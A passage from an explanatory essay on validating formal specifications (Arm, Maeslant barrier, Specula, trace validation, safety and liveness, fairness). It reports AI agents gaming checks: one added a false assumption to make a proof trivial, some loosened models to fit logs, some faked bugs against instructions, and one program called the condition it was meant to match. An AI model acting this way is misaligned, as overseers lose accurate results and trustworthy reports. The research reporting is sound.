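| Properties that ran out of time | 1 | 2 |

The unfinished invariants also put the finished proofs in doubt, because every proof about a step assumes that all 38 invariants hold beforehand. If one of them is false, any proof that relied on it does not establish its conclusion. Reid therefore claimed no guarantee and used the method to find bugs.

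It found twelve bugs in the formal text, two of them security bugs, and nine problems in the prose. Arm fixed all twelve bugs. The one Reid considered most serious involved memory accesses. With the security features off, the processor should treat every access as non-secure, but the solver found a case in which it treated accesses as secure. Arm had tested the specification extensively, but mostly with those features on, and had only partly tested the debugging features, so it is unclear how many of the twelve bugs had survived heavy testing. Many involved unlikely combinations, such as a fault that occurs while the processor is already dealing with another.

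The architects already knew about one of the twelve errors, so Reid used it to test the method. He asked them how they could tell it had occurred, without asking what caused it, and wrote a rule from their answer. The solver returned a counterexample that the architects recognised. After they corrected the specification, the rule passed.

Sometimes the rule was wrong. The manual stated that a processor entering lockup does not update its record of pending exceptions, which was true of the previous version of the architecture but not the current one. Another rule allowed only higher-priority exceptions to interrupt the processor. Reid amended it because it failed when a fault occurred during the return from an earlier exception. Where the prose was ambiguous, he formalised several readings, checked which held and asked the architects if that was what they meant. Without asking them, he would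 have been fitting the rules to the specification they were supposed to test.

The most tedious work was writing invariants. The solver kept returning counterexamples that began in nonsensical states, and for each one Reid had to convince himself that the processor could never reach that state, then add an invariant to exclude it and prove that too. The method could not check one rule, that a register's value becomes unknown, because doing so would mean comparing two runs.

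### The Maeslant storm surge barrier

When the sea rises, the Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam by floating two huge walls out into the river and sinking them. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) models the software that controls the barrier's pumps, valves and dock doors. The model has about 5,000 lines and 4.98 × 10¹⁴ states. The verification tools simplify the model and combine it with each property into a system of equations, which avoids visiting the states one at a time. They solved each system within forty minutes on a computer with 1.5 terabytes of memory.

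The team checked 40 properties, and 36 were valid immediately. Three more became valid after rephrasing. Experts on the barrier had deliberately left a condition out of one of these three to test whether the method would detect the omission, and it did. The last property was that the dock's pumps stay off while the wall is badly positioned. No rephrasing made it valid, and the team eventually learned that the function belonged to an earlier design and was obsolete.

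So all four corrections, at least as the paper describes them, were to the requirements. The team did find that the official design document allows more pumps to run during a malfunction than the electricity supply permits, but they found this while writing the model. Heimdahl's team also learned a good deal about its requirements by formalising them.

The result also depends on limits the team chose. They included only a representative selection of water levels, left out some combinations of failing pumps and valves, and assumed that the system above theirs sends commands in a sensible order. They drew the properties partly from the same document as the model, so a mistake in that document could have ended up in both, the risk Reid tried to avoid. Outsiders cannot check the model because the Dutch government keeps it confidential.

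Rules can also come from a program itself. The agents in *Specula* derive them from code, comments, tests and past bug reports. Cheng and colleagues report 249 bugs in 48 systems, all of which they reproduced in the running code. Developers have so far confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them. A textbook rule would have been wrong for the database MongoDB, because its users can choose to have it confirm an entry once most servers hold it in memory, before any has saved it to disk. The agents found the decision to allow this in the code's history and wrote a weaker rule. If that change had been a mistake, though, checking the code against a rule derived from it would not have revealed the mistake.

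### Rules that pass for the wrong reason

One of the 36 rules for the barrier is that the process Open Door finishes exactly when at least two switches report an open door. The rule would also pass in a model where Open Door never starts. This is a vacuous pass, in which a property holds only because the situation it describes never arises.

It is easy to produce one with the lock. Suppose that the modeller lets a client ask only when the other is idle:

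```
Ask(A)    when a = idle and b = idle    a becomes waiting
Ask(B)    when a = idle and b = idle    b becomes waiting
```

Because of a mistaken environment assumption, the model now has five reachable states, and in each of them at most one client is waiting for or holding the lock. The customer's sixth requirement says that if both clients are waiting and B asked first, B gets the lock first. The model checker reports that this holds, but only because both clients are never waiting at once. R1 holds too, and would still hold if someone deleted "b ≠ holding" from the guard of Grant(A) and "a ≠ holding" from that of Grant(B). The lock would then do nothing to stop both clients from holding it at once, and the search would not reveal this.

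Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa gave the first formal treatment of the problem in 1997. They proposed changing part of a property and checking whether the result changes. If the sixth requirement still passes when "B gets the lock first" is replaced with "false", then that part has no effect on the result, because the two clients never wait at the same time. Checking the trap property □ ¬(a = waiting ∧ b = waiting) shows this more directly, because it has no counterexample in the altered lock.

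In their experience, typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. This is one group's rule of thumb for early hardware drafts. A later check of more than 200 requirements for car components at Bosch found only one vacuous case, but it compared the requirements with each other, without a model of a system. Even the lower rate would justify an automatic check, and commercial model checkers now include one as standard, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

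Another safeguard is to break the model deliberately. *OxyMake* (2026), which describes a program that schedules computing jobs, includes two models with known defects alongside the correct ones, and the checks on the defective models should fail. If the two guards were deleted from the altered lock as the same kind of test, R1 would still pass.

A false assumption can also make a proof vacuous. In the trials for *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng and colleagues saw an AI agent add one to a proof about ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates servers. Anything follows from a falsehood, so the theorem became trivial to prove. Their software now rejects new assumptions.

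### Requirements that no system can meet

A set of requirements can also be contradictory before there is any model. *LTLGuard* (2026), a tool that translates English requirements into temporal logic, comes with an example that could be about the lock:

- Every request must be granted.
- Requests will not be granted.
- Some request will be made.

Any two of these requirements can hold together. The first two are compatible only if nobody ever asks, so a tool that checked just those two for a contradiction would find none. The third rules out that case, so the three together conflict. To check consistency, a solver looks for one run that satisfies every requirement. If there is none, it may return a small group of requirements that conflict on their own, which *STLSat* (2026) calls an unsatisfiable core, so that an engineer knows where to look. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software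 Requirements* (2026) describes a companion check for vacuity, which tests whether the condition in each "if ... then" requirement can ever be true.

Consistency is a weak test because requirements pass it if they all hold in a single run where the environment cooperates. R1 and R2 are consistent, since both hold in any run where the two clients release the lock promptly. Requirements are realizable if some system could meet them whatever its environment does within the stated assumptions. R1 and R2 are realizable only if we assume that clients holding the lock eventually release it.

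*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) applies this test to a robot that helps people dress. Its requirements were written in FRET, a NASA tool that divides them into related groups and has a solver check each group for conflicts. The solver found some. The team revised the requirements and ran the check again, because changing one requirement can create a conflict with another. FRET's check cannot yet handle probabilities, so it drops them. A requirement to do something 99% of the time becomes a requirement to do it always, and the tool may then report a conflict that the original requirement would not have caused. The check would also drop the one-in-ten-million probability from R5.

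## The third view: compare the specification with something outside it

The third view is that no internal check can show that a specification is the right one. A customer watching an animation notices only what looks wrong, and a search covers only the rules that somebody wrote down. If an engineer has misunderstood what the customer wants, the model, the rules and the expected results can all contain the same misunderstanding and still be consistent with one another. People who hold this view start from Rushby's remark that validating a top-level specification does not lend itself to definitive proof. Stock and colleagues, who quote the remark, suspect that this is why researchers in formal methods have given validation less attention than verification.

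Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems whose implementations had machine-checked proofs of correctness. They reviewed code and ran tests, and found 16 bugs, many of them serious. Some crashed servers, and some sent clients incorrect results.

Not all of these bugs were in specifications. On a mailing list about system safety, Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quoted the paper, which located the bugs in the specifications, in auxiliary tools and in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to its surroundings. Fonseca and colleagues found no bug in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching, and contrasted this with the known bugs of unverified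 systems. In the same discussion, Jones (2017) objected that the comparison should be with systems checked by other techniques at the same expense. The objection is fair if the claim is about the value of proof, but it doesn't change where the remaining bugs were.

MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, lists specifications that are too weak or too strong as one of the causes. Its example is whether a system carries out each request at most once. A client of the lock that gets no answer might resend its request, and the requirements leave open whether that counts as one request or two. A proof about the model cannot settle this, but an engineer could ask the customer, look at how an existing lock behaves, or have someone else formalize the requirements and see whether the results agree.

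### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) treats the user as the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Users have little time, so Lahiri wants measures that stand in for them, and bases these on soundness and completeness. A specification is sound if it accepts all correct behavior (C ⊆ S) and complete if it rejects all wrong behavior (S ⊆ C), where C is the set of correct behaviors and S is the set that the specification accepts.

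Suppose that a program should return the largest number m in a list a. Two lines specify this:

```
(1)  m ≥ x for every x in a
(2)  m is one of the numbers in a
```

For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the correct answer 5 satisfies both lines. If line 2 is missing, the specification also accepts 100. If line 1 is missing, it also accepts 3. In both cases it is sound but incomplete, like Rushby's specification of sorting that an empty list satisfies. With both lines, it accepts only the largest number in any non-empty list.

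Now suppose someone types > instead of ≥ in line 1. Line 2 requires m to be in the list, and no number is greater than itself, so the specification rejects every answer, including 5. It is complete because it accepts no wrong answers, but unsound because it rejects the correct one.

A verifier exposes only one of these two mistakes. A correct program fails the version with >, so the engineer learns of the problem at once. The same program satisfies line 1 on its own, so the verifier reports success and doesn't flag the missing line 2. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecRL* that this omission causes problems when another program calls this one, because the verifier uses only the called program's specification. Without line 2, it cannot prove that the returned number was in the list.

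### Testing a specification with deliberate mistakes

An engineer can estimate both qualities before any program exists, using a set of tests that each pair an input with the correct output. A sound specification should accept every pair. To estimate completeness, the engineer replaces the correct outputs with wrong ones, called mutations, and counts how many the specification rejects.

Huang and colleagues use such a count to train language models to write specifications. For the maximum, their wrong answers include these four:

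| List | Program's answer | Wrong answer | Line 1 alone | Both lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

Line 1 alone scores 1 out of 4. Both lines together score 3 out of 4 if line 2 applies only to non-empty lists. To score 4, a specification must also require −1 for an empty list, but −1 is the right answer only because the program returns it. Huang and colleagues take the program's outputs as the truth and say that their measure does not concern intent. If the program returned the second largest number by mistake, a specification that described this mistake exactly would get full marks.

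Tests that come from people avoid this problem, and they can correct expert judgment. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade duplicates. Reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, because it doesn't require the shared elements to appear. Automated scoring exposed this, and across the whole set it also found three specifications with wrong labels and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

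The wrong answers can also come from buggy programs. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) uses a verifier to check soundness on all inputs against a reference program, and estimates completeness from faulty variants of that program. One example asks for the largest prime factor of a number n, with the precondition that n is greater than 1 and not prime. A language model wrote a specification that required only that the result be a prime factor of n. The specification passed every test, but it was incomplete, because it would accept 2 for n = 12, where the answer is 3. It was also too broad, because it omitted the precondition. As a result, a verifier reported a bug in the correct program at n = 1, an input that no caller should supply.

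A third option, included in the 2024 framework IronSpec, is to change the specification and leave the program alone. If we add line 2 to a specification containing only line 1, the verifier confirms that the program still satisfies it. The program therefore does more than the original specification required, and someone should ask whether the extra line belongs there. It may not, if the specification allows more than one behavior on purpose. For example, a lock that always serves A first would satisfy a stricter model that requires that priority, but the original model deliberately left the order open. The verifier can find the difference between what a program does and what its specification requires, but the customer has to decide whether the missing requirement is an omission or was left out on purpose.

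### When specifications became cheap to write

Experts used to need months to write a formal model of a real system, as Cheng and colleagues did for their earlier models of ZooKeeper and the operating system kernel Asterinas. A coding agent can now produce one in seconds. Writing a model by hand at least forced somebody to think about each line, and Heimdahl's engineers and the Maeslant team both found errors that way. Engineers can now generate more specifications than they can read, and many of them look right.

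The typical failure is incompleteness, meaning that a specification accepts some faulty programs. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for specifications that GPT-5 wrote for short Python exercises. Among those that accepted the correct program, only 39.5% rejected every faulty variant.

Lahiri's remedy is to ask users a few well-chosen questions. For example, a request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or dropping both. His team's tool, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. The user may answer yes, no or undefined, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer. In a small study with 15 professional developers on benchmark problems, the share of AI-written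 code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

This is close to the first view, since a person looks at an example and says whether it is right, but here the computer picks examples on which plausible readings of the request give different results. If every candidate program rests on the same misreading, no input separates them, and the user never sees an example that would expose the mistake.

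### Checking a model against what a system did

For a system that already runs, engineers can compare a specification with recorded behavior. In trace validation, they check whether the model allows the runs that the system actually produced:

1. An engineer adds code to the program that records each relevant event and the values it changes.
2. The program runs and produces a log.
3. A tool starts the model in its initial state and looks for a step that matches the first entry in the log and leads to the recorded values. It then does the same for the next entry.
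4. If no step matches, the tool reports the point at which the model and the program diverge.

Logs are rarely complete, so newer tools let the model checker fill in missing values. When several processes run at once, the log may also leave the exact order of events uncertain. The tool then accepts the log if the model allows at least one order consistent with the recorded times.

Trace validation would have shown that the altered lock passed its checks vacuously, because a client could ask only when the other was idle. Two entries from a real lock's log, Ask(A) and then Ask(B), are enough to reject that model, since it has no step that matches the second entry.

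Amazon's cloud division, AWS, applies the same idea to systems in service. Its engineers write many of their models in P, a language that represents systems as communicating state machines. They used P, for example, to check the redesign that lets customers of the storage service S3 read a file immediately after writing it. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe PObserve, a tool AWS built in 2023 to check whether the events logged in tests and production are allowed by the P specification. Production logs are useful because they contain combinations of events that no tester thought of. Brooker and Desai do not report how many errors PObserve has found, so its value compared with ordinary testing is hard to judge.

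As with Arm's failed tests, a mismatch does not show which side is wrong. The error is more likely to be in the program if engineers have already model checked the design, as they usually have at AWS, and more likely to be in the model if someone derived it from existing code.

Trace validation tests whether a model accepts what the system does, which is soundness with the system as the reference. It does not test whether the model rejects anything, so a matching log is limited evidence that the model is correct. A model of the lock in which every step is always possible would match every log, including one from a lock that gave the file to both clients.

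### Specula

The agents in *Specula* ran into this problem because they repair their own models. An agent can make a model match a log by understanding the code better or by loosening the model until the log fits. Cheng and colleagues found that agents tend to loosen the model. They weaken guards, add steps or even copy values from the log into the model.

One case involved Kudu's version of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a list of entries identical on several servers. The model could not reproduce a log, so the agent changed the model to let a server always overwrite the end of its list with whatever the leader sent. The new model matched the log, but it also allowed a late message to erase an entry that the servers had already committed. A model checker found this violation of the rule that two servers never commit different entries at the same position. The correct repair overwrites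 entries only when they conflict with the leader's.

*Specula* therefore pairs the two methods. Trace validation rejects a model that is too strict to reproduce the logs, and model checking rejects one loose enough to break the protocol's rules. Once a model passes, the agents check it against more detailed rules. A violation at this stage can mean that the model is wrong, the rule is wrong or the program has a bug. To find out which, an agent tries to reproduce the same sequence of events in the real program, mostly by inserting delays. Its instructions forbid it to put the program directly into an illegal state. Of the violations that reached this step, 47.5% were real bugs, and 48.8% led the agents to correct a model or a rule.

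The agents had to repair the model for all 48 systems and revise rules for 36 of them. One rule, for the network operating system SONiC, was that the two gateways of a link are never both on standby. The model checker found four counterexamples, one after another, before the agent reached a rule that held. Each showed legitimate behavior, such as both gateways being on standby for a moment during a handover. An engineer would learn the system the same way, but revising a rule after each counterexample could also gradually excuse a bug, so the agents must cite evidence for each revision.

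Of the 249 bugs, 207 were new and 42 were known but not yet fixed. Model checking found 200, and the agents noticed the other 49 while reading and modelling the code. Most counterexamples were short, and those from exhaustive search had a median of 9 steps. A typical system took under four hours and cost $57.

GCC's developers had asked for a change to libgomp, the compiler's library for running parts of a program in parallel, to be checked. The run found a bug in the change and another that had been in the library for at least five years. Threads in libgomp wait for each other at a barrier. If an outside thread finished a task after all the others had gone to sleep there, one of them woke up with no indication that work remained and went back to sleep, so the program hung permanently. Ordinary tests hardly ever produce that order of events, but an agent reproduced it reliably by delaying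 the outside thread.

On five of the systems, *Specula* found 62 bugs. The same language model found 2 on its own and 3 with the standard tools for TLA+, the language in which the formal models are written. *Specula* also cost between 5 and 37 times as much per system as the unaided language model, so some of the difference may be due to effort. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Specula* found only 10 of the 62 bugs. In six other cases, the agent faked a bug by forcing the running program into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade.

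Cheng and colleagues argue that the pairing also keeps an agent from dismissing a real bug as a modelling error. If the agent tightens the model to exclude the bug, they expect trace validation to reject the tightened model. That works only if some log contains behavior that the tightened model forbids, and a bug like the one in libgomp may never have appeared in a log. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still differ from the code in ways nobody has caught.

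The rules are also only partly external. The agents cited code or comments as evidence for 87% of them, and documentation or reference literature for 20% (a rule can have several sources). Developers confirmed 68 bugs, which is better evidence that these rules matched someone's intentions. Of all the rules, 99.1% are safety properties like R1, so requirements like R2 remain mostly unexamined.

### Formalizing the same text twice

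A new system has no logs, and the user may have no time to answer questions. Engineers can then have the requirements formalized twice and compare the results. Language models make this easy, so the obvious approach is to generate many versions and take the most common one.

Dai and colleagues show how that goes wrong. In one task, the correct output is the last position in a list where the number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. One language model wrote 30 specifications for this task, and 5 were correct. Eight others all wrongly accepted −1 even when such a position exists, and a vote chose them. Voting can fail this way because a model is likely to repeat the same error when given the same text again.

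One method makes a language model express the requirement in two different ways. For each task, a program builds two small formal languages from fragments of the model's first attempts, and designs them so that the same requirement must have a different structure in each. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves that a version in one language is equivalent to a version in the other.

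Dai and colleagues then tested the accepted specifications on correct and faulty outputs. (They use "sound" and "complete" the other way round from Lahiri.) Depending on the language model and the benchmark, between 50% and 81% passed both kinds of test, compared with between 28% and 70% for voting. The method clearly improved on voting, but in the worst case half of the specifications it accepted were still wrong or unconfirmed. It also gave no answer for most tasks, accepting specifications for 30% of the tasks in one benchmark and 9% in the other, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. Correct specifications appeared among the first attempts for only 39% and 13% of the tasks, so voting must often have accepted wrong ones.

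Disagreement was sometimes more informative. Another task asked whether the first word contains any rotation of the second, but did not specify the answer when the second word is empty. In one language, 8 of 10 attempts required "no" for this case, and in the other all 10 required "yes". Neither answer is a mistake, but an engineer who sees the difference has a specific question to ask the user.

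Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested how independent such comparisons are, using the admission criteria of 96 clinical trials. One language model turned the criteria into a formal condition, another wrote a program to decide who was eligible, and a verifier checked whether the program agreed with the condition. In a first version, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 programs passed at the first attempt. The programs were unlikely to fail because the models could have differed in how they extracted the facts, but that step had already been done for them.

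When each side read the text for itself, agreement fell to 59.3%, even with the same language model in both roles. A pair of newer models agreed on only 34.4% of the trials and contradicted each other on 42.7%. The instructions may explain some of the disagreement, since Maji told one side to follow the wording literally and the other to infer what the doctors meant. Nobody had established the correct criteria, so we can't tell from these figures which side was right. In one trial, the program passed by calling the condition it was supposed to match. Anyone checking only the verifier's result would have counted this as agreement.

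### The reply from the first two views

Supporters of the first two views can answer that an outside reference is also partial. Tests cover only the inputs someone thought of, and logs cover only the runs that happened. An engineer could collect logs from a quiet office for a year without recording the run that triggers the lock's faulty overtaking rule, while a full search would find it immediately. *Specula* supports this answer, since model checking found four fifths of the bugs it reports. Trace validation mattered because it kept the models close enough to the code for the counterexamples to be worth pursuing.

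Users are also a partial reference, as the lock's late sixth requirement showed. If two engineers had independently formalized the original five requirements, both would probably have left the order of service open, so comparing their specifications would have shown no difference.

An existing system may also be the wrong thing to copy. Early cash machines dispensed the cash before returning the card, and some customers left their cards behind. A model that specified the same order would have matched every log those machines produced, despite this flaw.

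## Whether finite checks can settle that something eventually happens

No finite record of a run can settle R2, the requirement that the lock eventually grants every request. Logs, tests and animator sessions all end, and a client still waiting at the end may get the lock a second later if the run continues. A finite search of a model can settle R2 because the model also specifies what may happen next.

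### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, informally introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness". A safety property requires that something bad never happen, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined both terms formally. They treat a property as the set of infinite runs that satisfy it, and they extend a run that stops by repeating its last state forever.

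- P is a safety property if every run that breaks P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can meet P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite run has some continuation that meets P.

In symbols, where σ is an endless run, σᵢ its first i states, α a finite run and β an endless continuation:

safety: for every σ ∉ P there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β

liveness: for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

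R1 is a safety property because once both clients have held the lock at the same time, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. R2 is a liveness property because, however long A has waited, the run can still continue with a grant. A continuation here is any sequence of states, even one that the lock's model forbids.

The customer's sixth requirement, that the lock serve clients in the order they ask, is a safety property, although it sounds like R2. Alpern and Schneider list first-come-first-served as an example of safety. A lock violates this requirement at the moment it serves a client out of order, and a lock that never serves anyone satisfies it.

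Many requirements are neither. Rushby's square-root program must finish, and it must finish with the right answer. "If it finishes, the answer is right" is a safety property and "it finishes" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea needs none:

1. Let S contain every run whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in P. S is a safety property, and P lies inside it.
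2. Let L contain every run in P and every run outside S. A run that is in both S and L must be in P, so P = S ∩ L.
3. L is a liveness property. Take any finite run. If it has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations lie outside S, so they are in L too.

S is the part of P that a finite run can refute. For R1, S is R1 itself. For R2, S contains every run, so no finite run can refute R2.

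Alpern and Schneider also show that, given at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, so it is not very remarkable that every property can be split into safety and liveness. R1, for example, is the intersection of "R1 holds, or both clients end up idle forever" and "R1 holds, or both clients end up waiting forever", and any finite run can be extended to satisfy either one. The division into safety and liveness is useful because the two parts need different proofs. Proving safety requires an invariant, like those Reid wrote for Arm, while proving liveness requires a measure that cannot decrease forever.

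### Three verdicts on a finite run

A monitor is a program that watches a system run and reports whether it has met or broken a property. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, analyse a logic by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart that gives a monitor three possible verdicts:

- true, if every endless continuation of the observed run meets the property;
- false, if no continuation does;
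- undecided, in all other cases.

Once the verdict is true or false, it never changes. Amjad and colleagues treat "undecided" as the absence of a truth value, not a third truth value. The possibilities for the lock are as follows.

| Requirement | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| R1: A and B never hold the lock together | no | yes |
| The lock eventually grants this one request of A's | yes | no |
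| R2: the lock eventually grants every request | no | no |
| A holds the lock at some point in the first ten steps | yes | yes |

R2 gets no verdict because any finite run can continue in a way that breaks it or in a way that meets it. The run breaks R2 if A asks again and then waits forever, and meets R2 if the lock serves whoever is waiting and both clients then stay idle. The lock's model allows both continuations from each of its eight states, so knowing the model doesn't help either.

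The same thing shows up in the way many monitors work. After each state, the monitor replaces its formula with whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy. If it starts with R2 for client A, only two formulas ever appear:

- R2
- R2 ∧ ◇(a = holding)

The monitor switches to the second formula when A starts waiting and back to the first when A gets the lock. It never reaches "true" or "false". With R1, it keeps the same formula until both clients hold the lock, and then reaches "false". Amjad and colleagues prove that this rewriting gives exactly the three verdicts, and a proof assistant has checked the proof. The monitor must also recognize every formula that is trivially true or false, which can be slow.

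A property is monitorable if every finite observation has some extension that gives a final verdict. Every safety property is monitorable, and so is every property that can be confirmed from some finite part of each run that meets it. R2 is not monitorable. Other definitions are stricter or looser, and Amjad and colleagues arrange the definitions in a hierarchy. The strictest requires every run to get a verdict eventually, as in the last row of the table, while the loosest requires only that at least one finite run gets one. "Either B asks first, or the lock eventually grants every request" is monitorable only under the loosest definition, because the verdict is true at once if B asks first, but there will never be a verdict if A asks first.

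People sometimes say that liveness cannot be tested, which is too broad. By definition, no finite run can refute a liveness property. But a finite run can confirm some of them, as when a test ends because the program has finished. Amjad and colleagues even mention that the properties a finite run can always confirm could serve as another formalization of what Lamport meant by liveness. (Confirming that one run finished shows nothing about the next run, of course.)

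A tester who knows more than the observed states can also refute a liveness property. When the lock with the mistaken guards deadlocks after Ask(A) and Ask(B), the observed states don't settle whether R2 holds, but anyone with the model can see that it has failed.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart also proposed a version with provisional verdicts, in which the monitor treats an undecided run as if it were complete. The verdict on R2 would then be "presumably false" if the log stopped while a client was waiting, and "presumably true" otherwise. Amjad and colleagues object that such verdicts can be arbitrary. A light that flashes regularly meets the requirement to be on infinitely often, but the provisional verdict depends only on whether the light was on in the last recorded state. For a busy lock, the verdict on R2 would likewise depend mostly on when the log stopped.

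### Finding an endless violation in a finite model

A model checker can do better when the model has finitely many states. If B waits forever, the run must visit some state twice while B is waiting. The steps between the two visits can be taken again from that state, so the run can repeat them forever. Biere, Artho and Schuppan, in *Liveness checking as safety checking* (2002), describe such a counterexample as lasso-shaped, since a finite path leads into a loop. To find out whether B can wait forever, the tool only has to look for a lasso in which B keeps waiting throughout the loop.

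Here is one for the lock:

| Step | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| start | idle | idle |
| Ask(B) | idle | waiting |
| Ask(A) | waiting | waiting |
| Grant(A) | holding | waiting |
| Release(A) | idle | waiting |

The last state is the same as the one after Ask(B), so A can keep asking for the lock, taking it and releasing it forever while B waits. This is the overtaking that the customer noticed in the animator, and it breaks R2 as well as the order of service.

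Two identical entries in a log would not prove as much, because the real lock may depend on something the log leaves out. Suppose the lock uses a counter to let A overtake B at most ten times. The entry "A idle, B waiting" could then appear ten times before B got the lock, with the unlogged counter at a different value each time.

### Fairness assumptions

An even shorter run breaks R2. B asks, and then nothing ever happens. The model allows this because it fixes which steps are possible and doesn't require any of them to occur. Engineers exclude such runs with fairness assumptions, which come in two strengths. Weak fairness requires a step to occur if, from some point on, it stays possible. Strong fairness requires it to occur if it keeps becoming possible, even with interruptions. If E stands for "Grant(B) is possible" and G for "Grant(B) occurs", the two are

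weak: ◇□E ⇒ □◇G

strong: □◇E ⇒ □◇G

Weak fairness for Grant(B) excludes the run in which nothing happens after B requests the lock, but not the loop in the table, because Grant(B) is impossible whenever A holds the lock. Strong fairness also excludes the loop, because Grant(B) becomes possible again each time A releases the lock.

R2 also needs weak fairness for Release(A) and Release(B), or one client could keep the lock forever. It needs no assumption about Ask, because clients are allowed never to ask for the lock. With strong fairness for both grants and weak fairness for both releases, the model checker can report that R2 holds.

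That result assumes that both grants and releases are fair. The lock's programmer is responsible for making grants fair, and can no longer give A the fixed priority that the original model allowed. Whether releases are fair depends on the clients.

An assumption that is too strong can hide a real fault. For the lock with the mistaken guards, an engineer might assume that any step that becomes possible, even once, must eventually occur. When A asks for the lock, Grant(A) becomes possible, but if B asks before Grant(A) occurs, the lock deadlocks. Grant(A) will then never occur, so this run violates the assumption and the model checker disregards it. It disregards every other run that reaches the deadlock for the same reason. If clients also release the lock, the model checker reports that R2 holds, even though two ordinary requests can block the lock forever.

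The mistake was to exclude a finite run that the lock can perform. A fairness assumption should exclude only endless runs, so every finite run of the model should have at least one continuation that satisfies it. A model and an assumption that fit together in this way are called machine closed. Weak and strong fairness for the model's own steps always meet this condition. In the deadlock, strong fairness doesn't require Grant(A), because that step was possible once but doesn't keep becoming possible. The tool therefore still reports that A waits forever.

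Passing the test doesn't make an assumption true. Fairness for Release(A) passes it whether or not client A ever crashes.

### Turning liveness into safety

Searching for loops used to require its own algorithms, while many efficient tools existed for safety. Biere and colleagues found a way to use the safety tools for both. To check whether B can wait forever, their translation changes the lock's model roughly as follows:

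1. It adds a second copy of the variables a and b, which is empty at first.
2. At any moment when B is waiting, the model may save the current state in this copy. It may do so only once in a run.
3. A flag records whether B has held the lock since then.
4. The loop closes if, at least one step later, the current state equals the saved one and B has not held the lock.

"The loop never closes" is a safety property of the enlarged model, so a tool can check it by visiting states. In the run above, the model saves the state "A idle, B waiting" after Ask(B) and returns to that state after Release(A), which closes the loop.

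Additional flags handle fairness. If one flag records that Grant(B) was possible during the loop and another records that it never occurred, the loop violates strong fairness and no longer counts as a counterexample.

R2 is still not a safety property. The translation relies on the model having finitely many states, so it doesn't help a monitor that watches the real lock. It also makes the model larger. Without the fairness flags, the lock grows from 8 states to at most 56, because each of the 8 can occur either before a state is saved or with one of three saved states and either value of the flag. In general, the number of states can grow to roughly its square, which is a serious problem for a tool that lists them one by one. The translation has been more useful for solvers, which don't list them.

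*Avoiding the Shoals*, by Xia, Cimatti and colleagues, describes a later algorithm, rlive, which performs a series of safety checks instead of one large one. It checks requirements of the form ◇□q, so a counterexample must violate q infinitely often. When rlive rules out a possible counterexample, it uses the result to narrow the remaining search.

### When the search for loops misleads

All of this depends on states repeating. Suppose the modeller adds a variable that counts every grant of the lock. The count rises each time A takes the lock, so no state recurs, and B can starve without any loop.

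Because the new model is infinite, an engineer might limit the search to the first hundred grants. This is a reasonable partial check for R1, since any violation the tool finds is real and only later states go unexamined. For R2 it can be worthless, because the starving run reaches the limit before it repeats a state, and a tool that looks only for loops reports nothing. It would be better to remove the counter, or to cap it at a value that means "a hundred or more", so that states can repeat again.

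Symmetry reduction causes a different problem. To save memory, a tool may store only one of any two states that differ only in which client is which, which reduces the lock's eight states to five. This does not affect the check of R1, because R1 treats both clients alike. But R2 concerns one particular client throughout a run, and the reduced model no longer records which client that is.

Suppose the tool stores "A holding, B waiting" to represent both that state and its mirror image, "B holding, A waiting". A lock that serves two busy clients in turn alternates between these states, but the tool reaches the same stored state every time and may report that B starves. Conversely, if B keeps taking the lock while A starves, the stored states show A holding it, so an engineer who checks R2 only for A may miss the fault.

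### Proof by a decreasing measure

Searching a finite model cannot cover a lock that allows an unlimited number of clients. An engineer can instead prove R2 by finding a measure that keeps decreasing while a client waits and cannot decrease forever.

Suppose the lock serves clients in the order they ask. While B waits, let m be the number of clients that asked before B and have not yet released the lock.

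1. New requests join the queue behind B, so m never rises.
2. As long as m is above 0, the first of these clients either holds the lock or is next in line. Fairness ensures that it gets the lock and then releases it, which lowers m by one.
3. When m reaches 0, B is next. Grant(B) then stays possible until it occurs, so it must occur.

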